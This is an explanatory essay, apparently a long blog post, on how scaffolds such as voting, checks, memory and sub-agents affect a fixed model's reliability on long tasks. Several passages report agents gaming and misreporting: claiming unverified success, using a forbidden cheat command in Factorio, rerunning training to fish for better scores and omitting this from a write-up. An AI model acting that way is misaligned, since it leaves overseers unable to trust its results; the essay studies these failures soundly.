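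The puzzle met the third condition because the researchers supplied the solution method in every prompt. They acknowledge this and say they tested execution, which they distinguish from the insight needed to find a method. In a preliminary experiment, agents also voted on how to split up the multiplication of large numbers, and the researchers call the results promising.

A bigger objection is that a short program solves the Towers of Hanoi without any model calls. A scaffold that lets the model write and run code would get all the moves right with fewer model calls than voting on each step. Step-by-step voting is needed for work that no program can do, such as reading a million documents, where the steps are harder to define and the answers are harder to match.

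Even in this uniform puzzle, errors were not fully independent. A few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The scaffold also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because answers over about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. Discarding these answers reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

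### Steps the model usually gets wrong

The method fails on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping. With n checkers on each side, it takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so a puzzle with 13 on each side takes only 195. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the strategy and one call per move, as in the million-move experiment. Most moves had almost no errors, but on a few, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. Voting lowers accuracy on such steps. If a model is right 40% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three gives the right move only 23% of the time.

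This table gives the share of runs in which o4-mini solved the whole puzzle:

| Method | 11 a side | 12 a side | 13 a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Voting, lead of three | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| Voting with lookahead | 100% | 56% | 76% |

The last row is Pushkin and Abbé's own scaffold, which first asks for the next move several times and accepts the answer if every sample agrees. Otherwise, the model predicts eight moves at a time from both the current position and the one before, and the scaffold takes a vote on the predictions. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move in a larger puzzle right only half the time when it started from that position, but every time when it started two moves earlier. At 13 a side, the lookahead scaffold used nearly five times as many tokens as plain voting, but plain voting would have kept failing however many tokens it used.

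Many of the errors came from miscounting. o4-mini tended to leave out a checker when it wrote down the new position of a long row of identical ones. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would fix this, since the numbered disks in the Towers of Hanoi don't cause the same problem. They didn't test it, but if they are right, a small change to the prompt could remove an error that would remain even with a thousand votes.

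### How often models fail together

Different models had trouble with largely different moves in Checkers Jumping, which suggests that a scaffold could mix models to get past the hard ones. Elsewhere, models share many more errors. The usual measure is ρ, the average correlation between the errors of two models, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. The vote share of n models with correlation ρ varies about as much as that of

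n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters, and as n grows, this approaches 1/ρ.

Most measurements of correlation come from models that act as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) found a correlation of about 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, which makes them worth about two. Some of the correlation in the second study may be harmless, because it counted a judge as wrong whenever it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and a reasonable answer to an ambiguous question can do that.

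Changing the prompt helps less than changing the model. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels, measured a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. Its 21 judges were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, though the panel still did better than any single judge.

Models' errors are even more alike in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But this figure probably overstates how much the models share the same faults, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

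A low effective number of votes doesn't by itself limit accuracy. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a growing group of voters still converges on the truth if the shared cause never pushes a voter's chance of being right below one half. If it does so on some questions, the group's error rate approaches the share of those questions. This share was large on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

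Errors may become more correlated as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, and Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among accurate frontier judges, even those from different companies. Someone using the strongest fixed model would therefore gain less from a second opinion than these averages suggest.

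### How consistent agents are

An agent's average score can hide a lot of unreliability. In the earlier ten-task example, the model scored 42% on average but would solve only about 14% of the tasks ten times out of ten.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this kind of gap in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times and also changed the wording of instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. For a task with success rate p, they define consistency as

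(2p − 1)²,

which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, partly perhaps because a model that always fails counts as consistent.

Overall reliability rose only slightly over those two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, and almost none on GAIA. The agents handled tool failures well, but rewording a request could still change the result.

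A scaffold could use an agent's confidence to decide when to try again, but only if confidence is higher on runs that succeed than on runs that fail. Recent models distinguish the two better on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest are worse.

These results suggest that a better model doesn't automatically bring reliability, but they don't settle whether a scaffold can provide it. Rabanser and colleagues used one fairly simple scaffold for each benchmark, without voting, and warn that other scaffolds could give quite different results.

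### Checks during the work

The 37% figure assumes that the agent can't repair a mistake. Suppose instead that a check catches nine errors in ten and the agent redoes the step. The error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to about 90%. The check has to come before any irreversible action, such as a payment. Partly for this reason, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends that evaluators measure whether agents can recover from their failures.

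The software consultant Naresh Jain tested a scaffold of this kind in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026), an article on martinfowler.com. Agents had to build a web service that looks up products, calls a second service for orders and publishes a message after a successful search. All received a detailed brief. Half also had formal specifications with worked examples, plus tools that tested their code against these as they wrote it. A run succeeded only if the finished service passed all 178 acceptance tests, which the agents never saw.

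GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, succeeded in 3 of 10 runs without the scaffold and in all 10 with it. If the scaffold had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred experiments, although ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model, succeeded in all 10 runs both with and without the scaffold, but with it Sol used about 10 times as many tokens, took 3 times as long and cost 7 times as much. Luna with the scaffold cost $0.27 per run, a third less than Sol without it.

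Luna's rejected runs still passed 94.8% of the functional checks, according to *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), an AI agent's summary of the experiment. Typical faults were a wrong status code after a timeout, an unexpected header on a message and a misnamed setting. The model could evidently write such a service, so this gain came from eliciting an ability it already had.

Retrying would also have helped if the acceptance tests could have been used to choose among finished attempts. With a success rate of 30%, ten plain runs of Luna would include at least one success 97% of the time. Jain's scaffold succeeded in one run by finding the faults earlier. His experiment covered a single new service with an unusually complete brief, and it doesn't separate the effect of the specifications from that of the tests.

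Very small models need more basic help. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes models that stop before writing the required file, repeat one action until the budget runs out, or report success without checking. Its scaffold inspects the working folder and rejects a model's claim to have finished if the checks fail. A model with about two billion weights scored 0.82 in this scaffold and 0.27 in the best of three others. In those three, 53 of its 54 runs ended within two minutes, although each run was allowed at least 90 minutes.

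That comparison changes the whole scaffold, so it can't show which part helped. In a separate test, Wang and Huang switched off five of the six completion checks, which lowered the average score by 0.15. Putting the same instruction in the prompt didn't close the gap, so the improvement depended on code that enforced it.

### Which errors a scaffold can remove

Voting can remove errors that vary from one attempt to the next, and a much longer task requires only a slightly larger winning margin. Because a few votes are enough to remove these errors, the gains run out early. After that, more votes only reproduce the answers the model already gives most often.

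Checks can catch consistent errors as well as random ones. They can confirm that a file exists, that a program meets its specification or that numbers add up. But they cover only what someone has managed to specify, and catching an error doesn't help if the model makes it again on every retry.

A scaffold can remove a consistent error only by changing what the model works with, as lookahead did in Checkers Jumping, or by rewording the step, handing it to a program or giving it to a model with different weaknesses. Someone has to find the error first, so progress is likely to be slower and less predictable than with voting.

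A fixed model has an advantage here because it keeps failing in the same places. Hard steps differ between models, so engineers who switch to a new one have to look for its weak points again. A company that used the same model for ten years could keep adding fixes long after voting had stopped helping, at least in work where it can detect failures.

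## Whether scaffolds can keep a model coherent over long tasks

In the million-move puzzle, a few lines of text contained everything the model needed for its next move. The scaffold could therefore start each call afresh, and individual steps didn't get harder as the task got longer. The state of most long projects can't be summarized so briefly. A programmer's next change may depend on why she rejected a design two weeks ago, and if the record of that decision is gone, having ten copies of a model vote on the change won't recover it.

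### How long tasks go wrong

The record of a long task has to fit into the context window, and Anthropic found that models tend to lose coherence as the window fills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had "context anxiety", meaning it tended to wrap up its work early when it estimated that it was near its context limit.

Early mistakes stay in the record too. An agent may leave a filter out of a database query and then reuse the inflated counts in every later step. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) points out that the results can then be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

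*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analyses 2,620 agent runs in which people labelled every step as correct or incorrect. Most failures began with a reasoning or planning error. Coding agents usually didn't notice these errors themselves, but they often recovered because feedback from the environment exposed them. Computer-use agents noticed their errors but had less feedback and stayed stuck. Current models couldn't reliably find the point where a run had gone wrong.

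### Models that read their own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's past errors cause new ones. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, which takes no planning or outside knowledge.

If each turn succeeded with the same probability p, a model would have an even chance of getting through

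ln(0.5) / ln(p)

turns without a mistake. That is 69 turns at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. But accuracy fell as the task went on. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, yet more than half of its runs contained a mistake within 15 turns.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion weights were still nearly perfect, so length alone did not explain their errors. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This may happen because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of errors is most likely to continue with another error.

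Voting barely helped. Asking the model to recheck its total each turn had mixed results, partly because the rechecking filled the context window. Showing the model only the last few turns helped a lot, but this works only when the recent turns contain everything the model needs, as they do with a running total.

Reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models. In reasoning mode, they were as accurate at turn 100 as before, even when every answer in the history was wrong. They worked out each turn without referring back to those answers.

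Today's frontier models are reasoning models, so they may not show self-conditioning in this simple form, but the contents of the record still affect them. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze 319 agent runs in which the agent had saved a wrong value. They edited the record but left the wrong value in place, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They measured the share of the next few unfinished items, usually including the wrong one, that ended up correct.

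A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the right value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length with no useful content. In another version, the record falsely showed that the agent had saved the right value, which lowered the share from 50% to 44% even though the agent could still read the right value.

One edit is a user message and the other is part of the agent's own history, so they differ in more than honesty. Most runs also reached their step limit. But a second experiment, on AppWorld, had a similar result. When a database change had not taken effect, the models completed 45% of tasks if the receipt reported failure, but only 28% if it reported success. These models can evidently make good use of a recorded error if it is clearly labeled as an error. A scaffold that shortens or rewrites the history therefore has to keep a record of the mistakes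 that still need fixing.

### Summaries, notes and fresh sessions

The simplest remedy for a full context window is compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. But it is hard to know which details later steps will need, according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*. Anthropic therefore keeps the complete log outside the context window, where the agent can fetch any part of it. The agent can then recover a detail missing from the summary, but only if it realises it should look.

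Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, relied on files and fresh sessions instead. The AI Engineer conference's notes on a 2026 talk describe the procedure:

1. An initialiser agent turns a request, such as a clone of the chat program Slack, into a list of features. Each has a flag for whether it passes its tests.
2. The same agent creates a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which stores every version of the code.
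3. A coding agent starts with an empty context window, reads the progress file and builds one feature.
4. It updates the files and stops, and a new session takes over.

A summary of *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* lists the failures this setup was meant to prevent. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with the code half-finished. In later sessions, agents saw that much of the work was done and declared the project complete. They also marked features as done without testing them from end to end. The list of features shows the agent the goal at the start of each new session, though an agent can still damage the list. Anthropic's team stored it in JSON because their models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text notes.

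Starting a fresh session also stopped Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety, which compaction had not done. Each restart takes extra time and tokens, and the new session has only the information in the files. Anthropic dropped the fresh sessions once Opus 4.5 made them unnecessary.

### Sub-agents, planners and checkers

Handing work to sub-agents saves space in the main agent's context window. The scaffold in *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also saves space by storing a long text in a file. The model then writes code to search the file or passes pieces of it to sub-agents.

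This helped some models much more than others. On OOLONG, a test that requires combining information from across a very long text, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 0.70 in Prime Agent and 0.42 in Pi. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.90 in Prime Agent and 0.92 in Claude Code. On eight of nine long-context tests, Opus's scores in the two scaffolds differed by no more than 5 points. Karten and colleagues give no margins of error, and Claude Code may simply be a stronger scaffold than Pi.

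In a follow-up from March 2026, Anthropic added a planner and a separate checker. The planner expanded a one-sentence request for a video game maker into 16 features, spread over ten stages. Before each stage, the builder and the checker agreed on the criteria for finishing it, and one stage had 27. The checker then clicked through the running program as a user would and sent back a list of faults.

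A single agent given the same request produced a program whose games didn't respond to the player. The three-agent version produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. This is weak evidence because each setup was run only once, and a fairer comparison would have used 20 single-agent runs and a tester to pick the best. The engineer also had to revise the checker's instructions over several rounds, because at first it found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the program.

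With Opus 4.6, the builder no longer needed to work in stages, but the checker still found gaps. For example, in a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, argues that finishing them depends increasingly on the scaffold and less on the model. The survey also finds that models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. It discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are especially bad at correcting. If that is right, outside checks will remain useful for strong models. But the longest runs so far suggest that the model matters more than the survey argues.

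### A compiler, a browser and a factory

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic (2026) describes a two-week project in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. The scaffold was a loop that started a new session whenever one ended. Each agent claimed a task by creating a file with the task's name, worked on its own copy of the code and merged the result. No agent was in charge, and new sessions used progress files to find out what others had done.

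After nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler. It could build a working version of Linux for three processor families, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback. When the agents first tried to compile Linux, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. He then changed the test program so that GCC, an established compiler, handled most of the files and the new compiler handled a random selection. If the resulting system failed, the new compiler had probably mishandled one of its files, so each agent could look for a different bug. This scaffold change produced a large gain, but it was devised by a person who understood why the agents were stuck.

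Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. He tried hard to fix its remaining faults, but new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. One stage of starting Linux on x86 processors requires 16-bit code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiles that stage instead. Even with every optimisation turned on, the agents' compiler produced less efficient code than GCC with every optimisation turned off.

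Carlini had given earlier models the same project to test how far each could get. Opus 4.5 wrote a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. The new model got much further, though better scaffolding may account for part of the improvement.

A similar project at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, ran for about a week and produced over a million lines of code for a web browser. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive as saying that the browser "kind of works". The programmer Simon Willison reports that the published code at first failed its automated checks and lacked build instructions. After Cursor added them, he got a working browser window. The volume of code is therefore a poor measure of a run's success.

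In the longest run that Karten and colleagues describe in detail, Claude Sonnet 5 spent seven days playing Factorio, a game about mining resources, researching technologies and building automated factories. The main agent started 633 sub-agents in 149 waves, with no more than seven active at once. Together they used 23.4 million output tokens and completed 24 of the game's 196 technologies. At one point the agent reset the game world, which cut its technologies from five to one, but it recovered.

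The agent was still making progress when the run ended, so it stayed on its task for a week. It was slow, using about a million output tokens per technology. How much the sub-agents contributed is unknown because there was no matching run in a simpler scaffold.

Karten and colleagues do make such a comparison on another long task, in which agents try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model, with one run lasting 85.5 hours. They ran each of three models in Prime Agent and in another scaffold. The choice of scaffold made little difference to the final results compared with the variation between runs, though with only two or three runs per scaffold, the comparison could have missed a moderate gain. The scaffold did change how the agents worked. DeepSeek V4 Pro carried out about six times as many side experiments per training run in Prime Agent as in Claude Code.

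Like Redwood Research, Karten and colleagues found that models struggle to use sub-agents well, and they expect the largest gains to come from training models inside the scaffold.

### Time horizons in different scaffolds

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in hours of human expert work, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. If elaborate scaffolds kept models coherent for longer, they should lengthen this horizon.

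METR (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, the simple loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where an adviser suggests strategies, several agents propose actions and others rate them. To see whether the differences could be luck, METR resampled its results many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, nearly an even split, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its horizon.

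Some failures looked like problems with goals. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan and didn't identify its solution as poor until the last step, then submitted it anyway rather than going back. Claude Code prompts the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and METR's researcher wondered whether the model gave too much priority to ticking off the items. Such a list helps an agent remember its plan, but it may also make the agent slower to abandon a plan that isn't working.

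Retrying has limited value on these tasks. Of those that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest.

METR's comparison is good evidence that popular scaffolds don't greatly extend the tasks a model can do alone within a few hours. It is weaker evidence about projects that last for days, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours and leaves out work that splits easily into independent parts, where teams of agents should help most. Claude Code and Codex are also made for people who check in on the work, but METR tested them without anyone checking in.

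### Written memory as a substitute for learning

It is harder for notes to make a model better at the next task as well as the current one. Patel doubts that written notes can pass on skill at all. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested several kinds of memory with three fixed models. The agents stored their experiences over ten rounds of practice tasks, then attempted tasks they had not seen.

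One kind of memory kept full records of past attempts. A second kept lessons, such as rules and strategies, that the model had drawn from those records. A third kept both. Wang and colleagues' own design keeps only the records, writes fresh guidance for each task when that seems useful, and throws the guidance away afterwards. This table gives success rates on ALFWorld, a set of household chores in a text-based world, and ScienceWorld, which has simple science experiments:

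| Benchmark and model | No memory | Records | Lessons | Both | Temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout | 29% | 42% | 43% | 33% | 55% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70% | 84% | 85% | 82% | 96% |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-31B | 73% | 96% | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| ScienceWorld, Llama-4-Scout | 9% | 20% | 19% | 7% | 31% |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 27% | 44% | 34% | 36% | 53% |
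| ScienceWorld, Gemma-4-31B | 44% | 52% | 47% | 56% | 54% |

Most of these gains are large, and no weights changed, so some useful experience clearly fits into text. But permanent lessons rarely beat the plain records, even though a good lesson should be more useful. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, records did better than lessons with all three models.

Lessons from past attempts could also make a model perform much worse. ExpeL, an older method that stores such lessons, cut Llama-4-Scout's success rate on ALFWorld from 29% to 7%, but raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 70% to 88%. The weaker model may have drawn worse lessons or been worse at telling when they applied.

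Wang and colleagues suggest that a bad lesson can return even after it is deleted. When the agent follows a wrong rule, the record of that attempt contains the resulting mistakes, and the model can later derive the same rule from that record. They found links between earlier and later lessons that fit this explanation but don't prove it. Discarding guidance after each task prevents its direct reuse, but its effects can persist in the records.

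A scaffold can also store a skill as a program, as Zvi proposed in his reply to Patel. *Prime Agent*, Prime Intellect's announcement of the scaffold used in the Factorio run, describes an agent that turned its successes into reusable skills and its failures into notes. Its factories became more efficient from one run to the next. Then it discovered a command that put resources directly into its machines. It used the command despite regular reminders not to cheat, and started saving more efficient ways of cheating as skills. The memory preserved whatever raised the score, so its value depended on the quality of the scoring.

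These results weaken Patel's claim but don't refute it. Household chores and science experiments come in a few recurring types, so a record of one attempt often helps with the next. The jobs Patel has in mind are less repetitive, so such records may help less.

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) stores lessons as small additions to the model's weights. When agents attempted the same tasks again, they repeated fewer mistakes, and the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 51.7% to 65.5%. Repeated mistakes had evidently been lowering the score a lot. Someone who has to keep the weights fixed can't use this method, though good notes might prevent some of those mistakes.

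## Whether scaffolds can supply judgment

A scaffold can keep a model working on a project for a week, but something still has to decide what work to do. When Carlini's 16 agents all got stuck on the same compiler bug, they kept overwriting each other's fixes until he worked out what was wrong. Judgment here means choosing what to try, noticing that a result is wrong, and knowing what matters when no test exists. If a scaffold has to get all of this from a fixed model, that model's judgment limits what the scaffold can do. But a scaffold can sometimes reduce the judgment needed by checking the model's answers, and it can also bring in judgment from people, data and other models.

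### Checking and producing

Many tasks have answers that are easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A proof may take years to find, yet a proof checker can check a formal version in minutes. When such a check exists, the model doesn't have to identify which of its attempts is right, because ordinary code can discard the failures.

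Checking helps less when it is slow or incomplete. A program can pass a thousand tests and still have a bug. In experimental science, a check may take months of laboratory work. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science* (2026), and the scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week but that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. A laboratory with such a backlog gains little from more hypotheses unless someone can judge which ones to test. For some work, such as designing a clear chart, checking the result takes much the same taste as producing it.

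### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose a verifier passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model succeeds with probability p, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + 0.05 × (1 − p)).

A model that succeeds 20% of the time produces 20 right answers and 80 wrong ones in 100 attempts. A verifier that accepts every right answer and about 5% of wrong ones accepts the 20 and about 4 of the 80, so 83% of the accepted answers are right. On a harder task, where the model succeeds 1% of the time, the same verifier accepts one right answer and about five wrong ones in 100 attempts, so only 17% are right.

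More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts an answer, but they don't change these percentages, because every attempt has the same odds. On the harder task, 100 attempts almost always produce an accepted answer, but the first one accepted is still wrong five times out of six. An additional check that compares the accepted answers might help if the wrong ones all differ.

A second verifier helps much more. If it is as good as the first and makes its mistakes independently, only 0.25% of wrong answers get past both:

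| Model's success rate | Accepted answers that are right, one verifier | Accepted answers that are right, two independent verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 99% |
| 5% | 51% | 95% |
| 1% | 17% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 29% |

Halving the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts doubles the odds that an accepted answer is right. On hard tasks, this has about the same effect as doubling the model's success rate. Better verifiers could therefore keep improving results with a fixed model, as long as the new checks catch mistakes that the old ones miss.

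Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this limit in practice. They had models write short programs, used each problem's standard tests as the verifier, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to check which accepted programs worked. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. As a result, several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

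Stroebl and colleagues also penalized each wrong program. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even if the attempts themselves were free. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have a 20% success rate and half have 1%, and the scaffold stops at the first answer accepted by the verifier, which passes 5% of wrong answers. About 61% of the answers accepted in the first ten attempts are right. By then the scaffold has finished nearly all the easier tasks, so only about 30% of those accepted in the next ten are right. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, the second ten attempts do more harm than good.

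Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests, and the models are now old. People wrote those tests, and Stroebl and colleagues left open what would happen if models wrote them. Greenblatt's agents have since written their own test suites and used them to complete months of software work, so a strong model can accomplish a lot with imperfect tests. Proof checkers don't have this problem because they accept no wrong proofs.

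### A model that reviews its own steps

When there is no mechanical check, a scaffold can ask the model to review its own work. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a reviewer that sees each step before the agent carries it out and either approves or replaces it. The same model serves as both agent and reviewer, and the reviewer can't see the right answer.

In some runs the reviewer also had notes. To produce them, another AI agent studied a small model's failures on practice tasks and wrote tools, automatic checks and advice to prevent them. Ye and colleagues tested these both directly, as a code scaffold around the agent, and as written guidance for the reviewer. One rule for chemistry tasks was that the proposed ingredients must account for all the atoms in the product other than hydrogen. This table gives the share of 100 USPTO chemistry tasks that each model solved:

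| Model | Bare scaffold | Code scaffold | Self-review, no notes | Self-review with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 66% | 53% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31% | 56% | 30% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 58% | 32% | 57% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16% | 48% | 12% | 36% |

The weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and Ye and colleagues judged that its changes did more harm than good. Without notes, reviewing lowered its score from 16% to 12%, though a difference of four tasks could be chance. With notes it scored 36%, well above the bare scaffold but 12 points below the code scaffold. This model evidently did better when code applied the rules than when it had to judge whether a rule was relevant.

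The two strongest models improved little from self-review alone, but much more when they also had the notes. Across chemistry, spreadsheet and AppWorld tasks, self-review alone raised their average score from 68.6% to 69.2%, while self-review with notes raised it to 81.1%, 3 points above the code scaffold. The models had enough judgment to apply the advice in the notes well, but most of the gain depended on having that advice.

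The advice was shaped by the failures of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, yet the far stronger GPT-5.6 Sol gained 17 points with it on the chemistry tasks. This is encouraging for anyone with a fixed frontier model, since there is no stronger model whose mistakes they could use. But the method needs practice tasks on which someone can tell success from failure, and much of the work that calls for judgment has no such tasks.

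### Research and office work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work and grades the results as it would an employee's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the group's standard. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the key findings. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that are easy to grade, so they may not measure this kind of work well.

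A scaffold can easily make a model try again, but then it has to choose between the attempts. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so models may not choose well.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a failure of judgment in an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with the token limit set too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it reported this as a key finding about those models. In general, the models Epoch tried out did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch's graphics, though it could make a basic chart well enough that Epoch now partly automates that step.

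A single line of code could have stopped GPT-6 Astra's experiment when too many runs came back empty. A checklist could cover more cases by requiring the agent to explain every failed run before drawing conclusions. Experienced researchers know many such rules, but Fable 5.1 could not have learned from a list of them which parts of its chart to leave out.

Sometimes a model recognises a problem and carries on anyway. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each to invent a better way to train a model. The benchmark was a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for training time, Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement and Fable 5 achieved none.

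Both agents reran nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. The transcripts show they knew this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the reruns out of its write-up. A scaffold could prevent this trick by fixing the number of runs in advance, or by retraining the chosen method from scratch and counting only the new score. Either rule would make the reports more honest but would not give the agents better ideas.

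Better ideas might not have been enough either, since newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still fell short of its result. The test covers only one paper, but it suggests that both coming up with a research idea and carrying it out take judgment.

### Judgment from people

People can supply some of the judgment in advance. In Jain's experiment with GPT-6 Luna, the formal specifications and worked examples already defined what the web service should do, so the model only had to meet them. This works well when someone knows what they want and can write it down.

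Taste is harder to write down, but a scaffold can learn some of it from ratings. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a study in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. They judged how new and feasible each idea was, how likely it was to be true, and whether they would adopt it. Automated judges, including leading models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. Finding relevant papers for the model or telling it to act as a scientist helped only slightly.

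Training on the ratings helped much more. A judge based on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, predicted the scientists' ratings up to 27% better than leading models did. Such a judge could add judgment to a scaffold by choosing among a frontier model's ideas, without changing that model's weights, though training it took more than 25,000 sets of ratings.

A judge trained on the scientists' ratings also copies their preferences. They favoured ideas that resembled their own and valued likely truth above novelty, so the judge might reject an unusual idea that later proved important. It can also choose only among the ideas it receives. None of the models in the study suggested without prompting that an effect might not exist, which people did more freely. A scaffold could ask for such hypotheses, but someone still has to notice that they are missing.

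### Forecasting bots

Nobody can check a forecast on the day a bot makes it, so forecasting takes judgment, but events later provide a score. The leading bots are usually frontier models in a scaffold of prompts, tools and research steps, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments for them and compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

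100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it).

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20. On a typical yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means they gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. According to *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), the average had improved to −1.25 by spring 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), it was −0.26, statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another benchmark.

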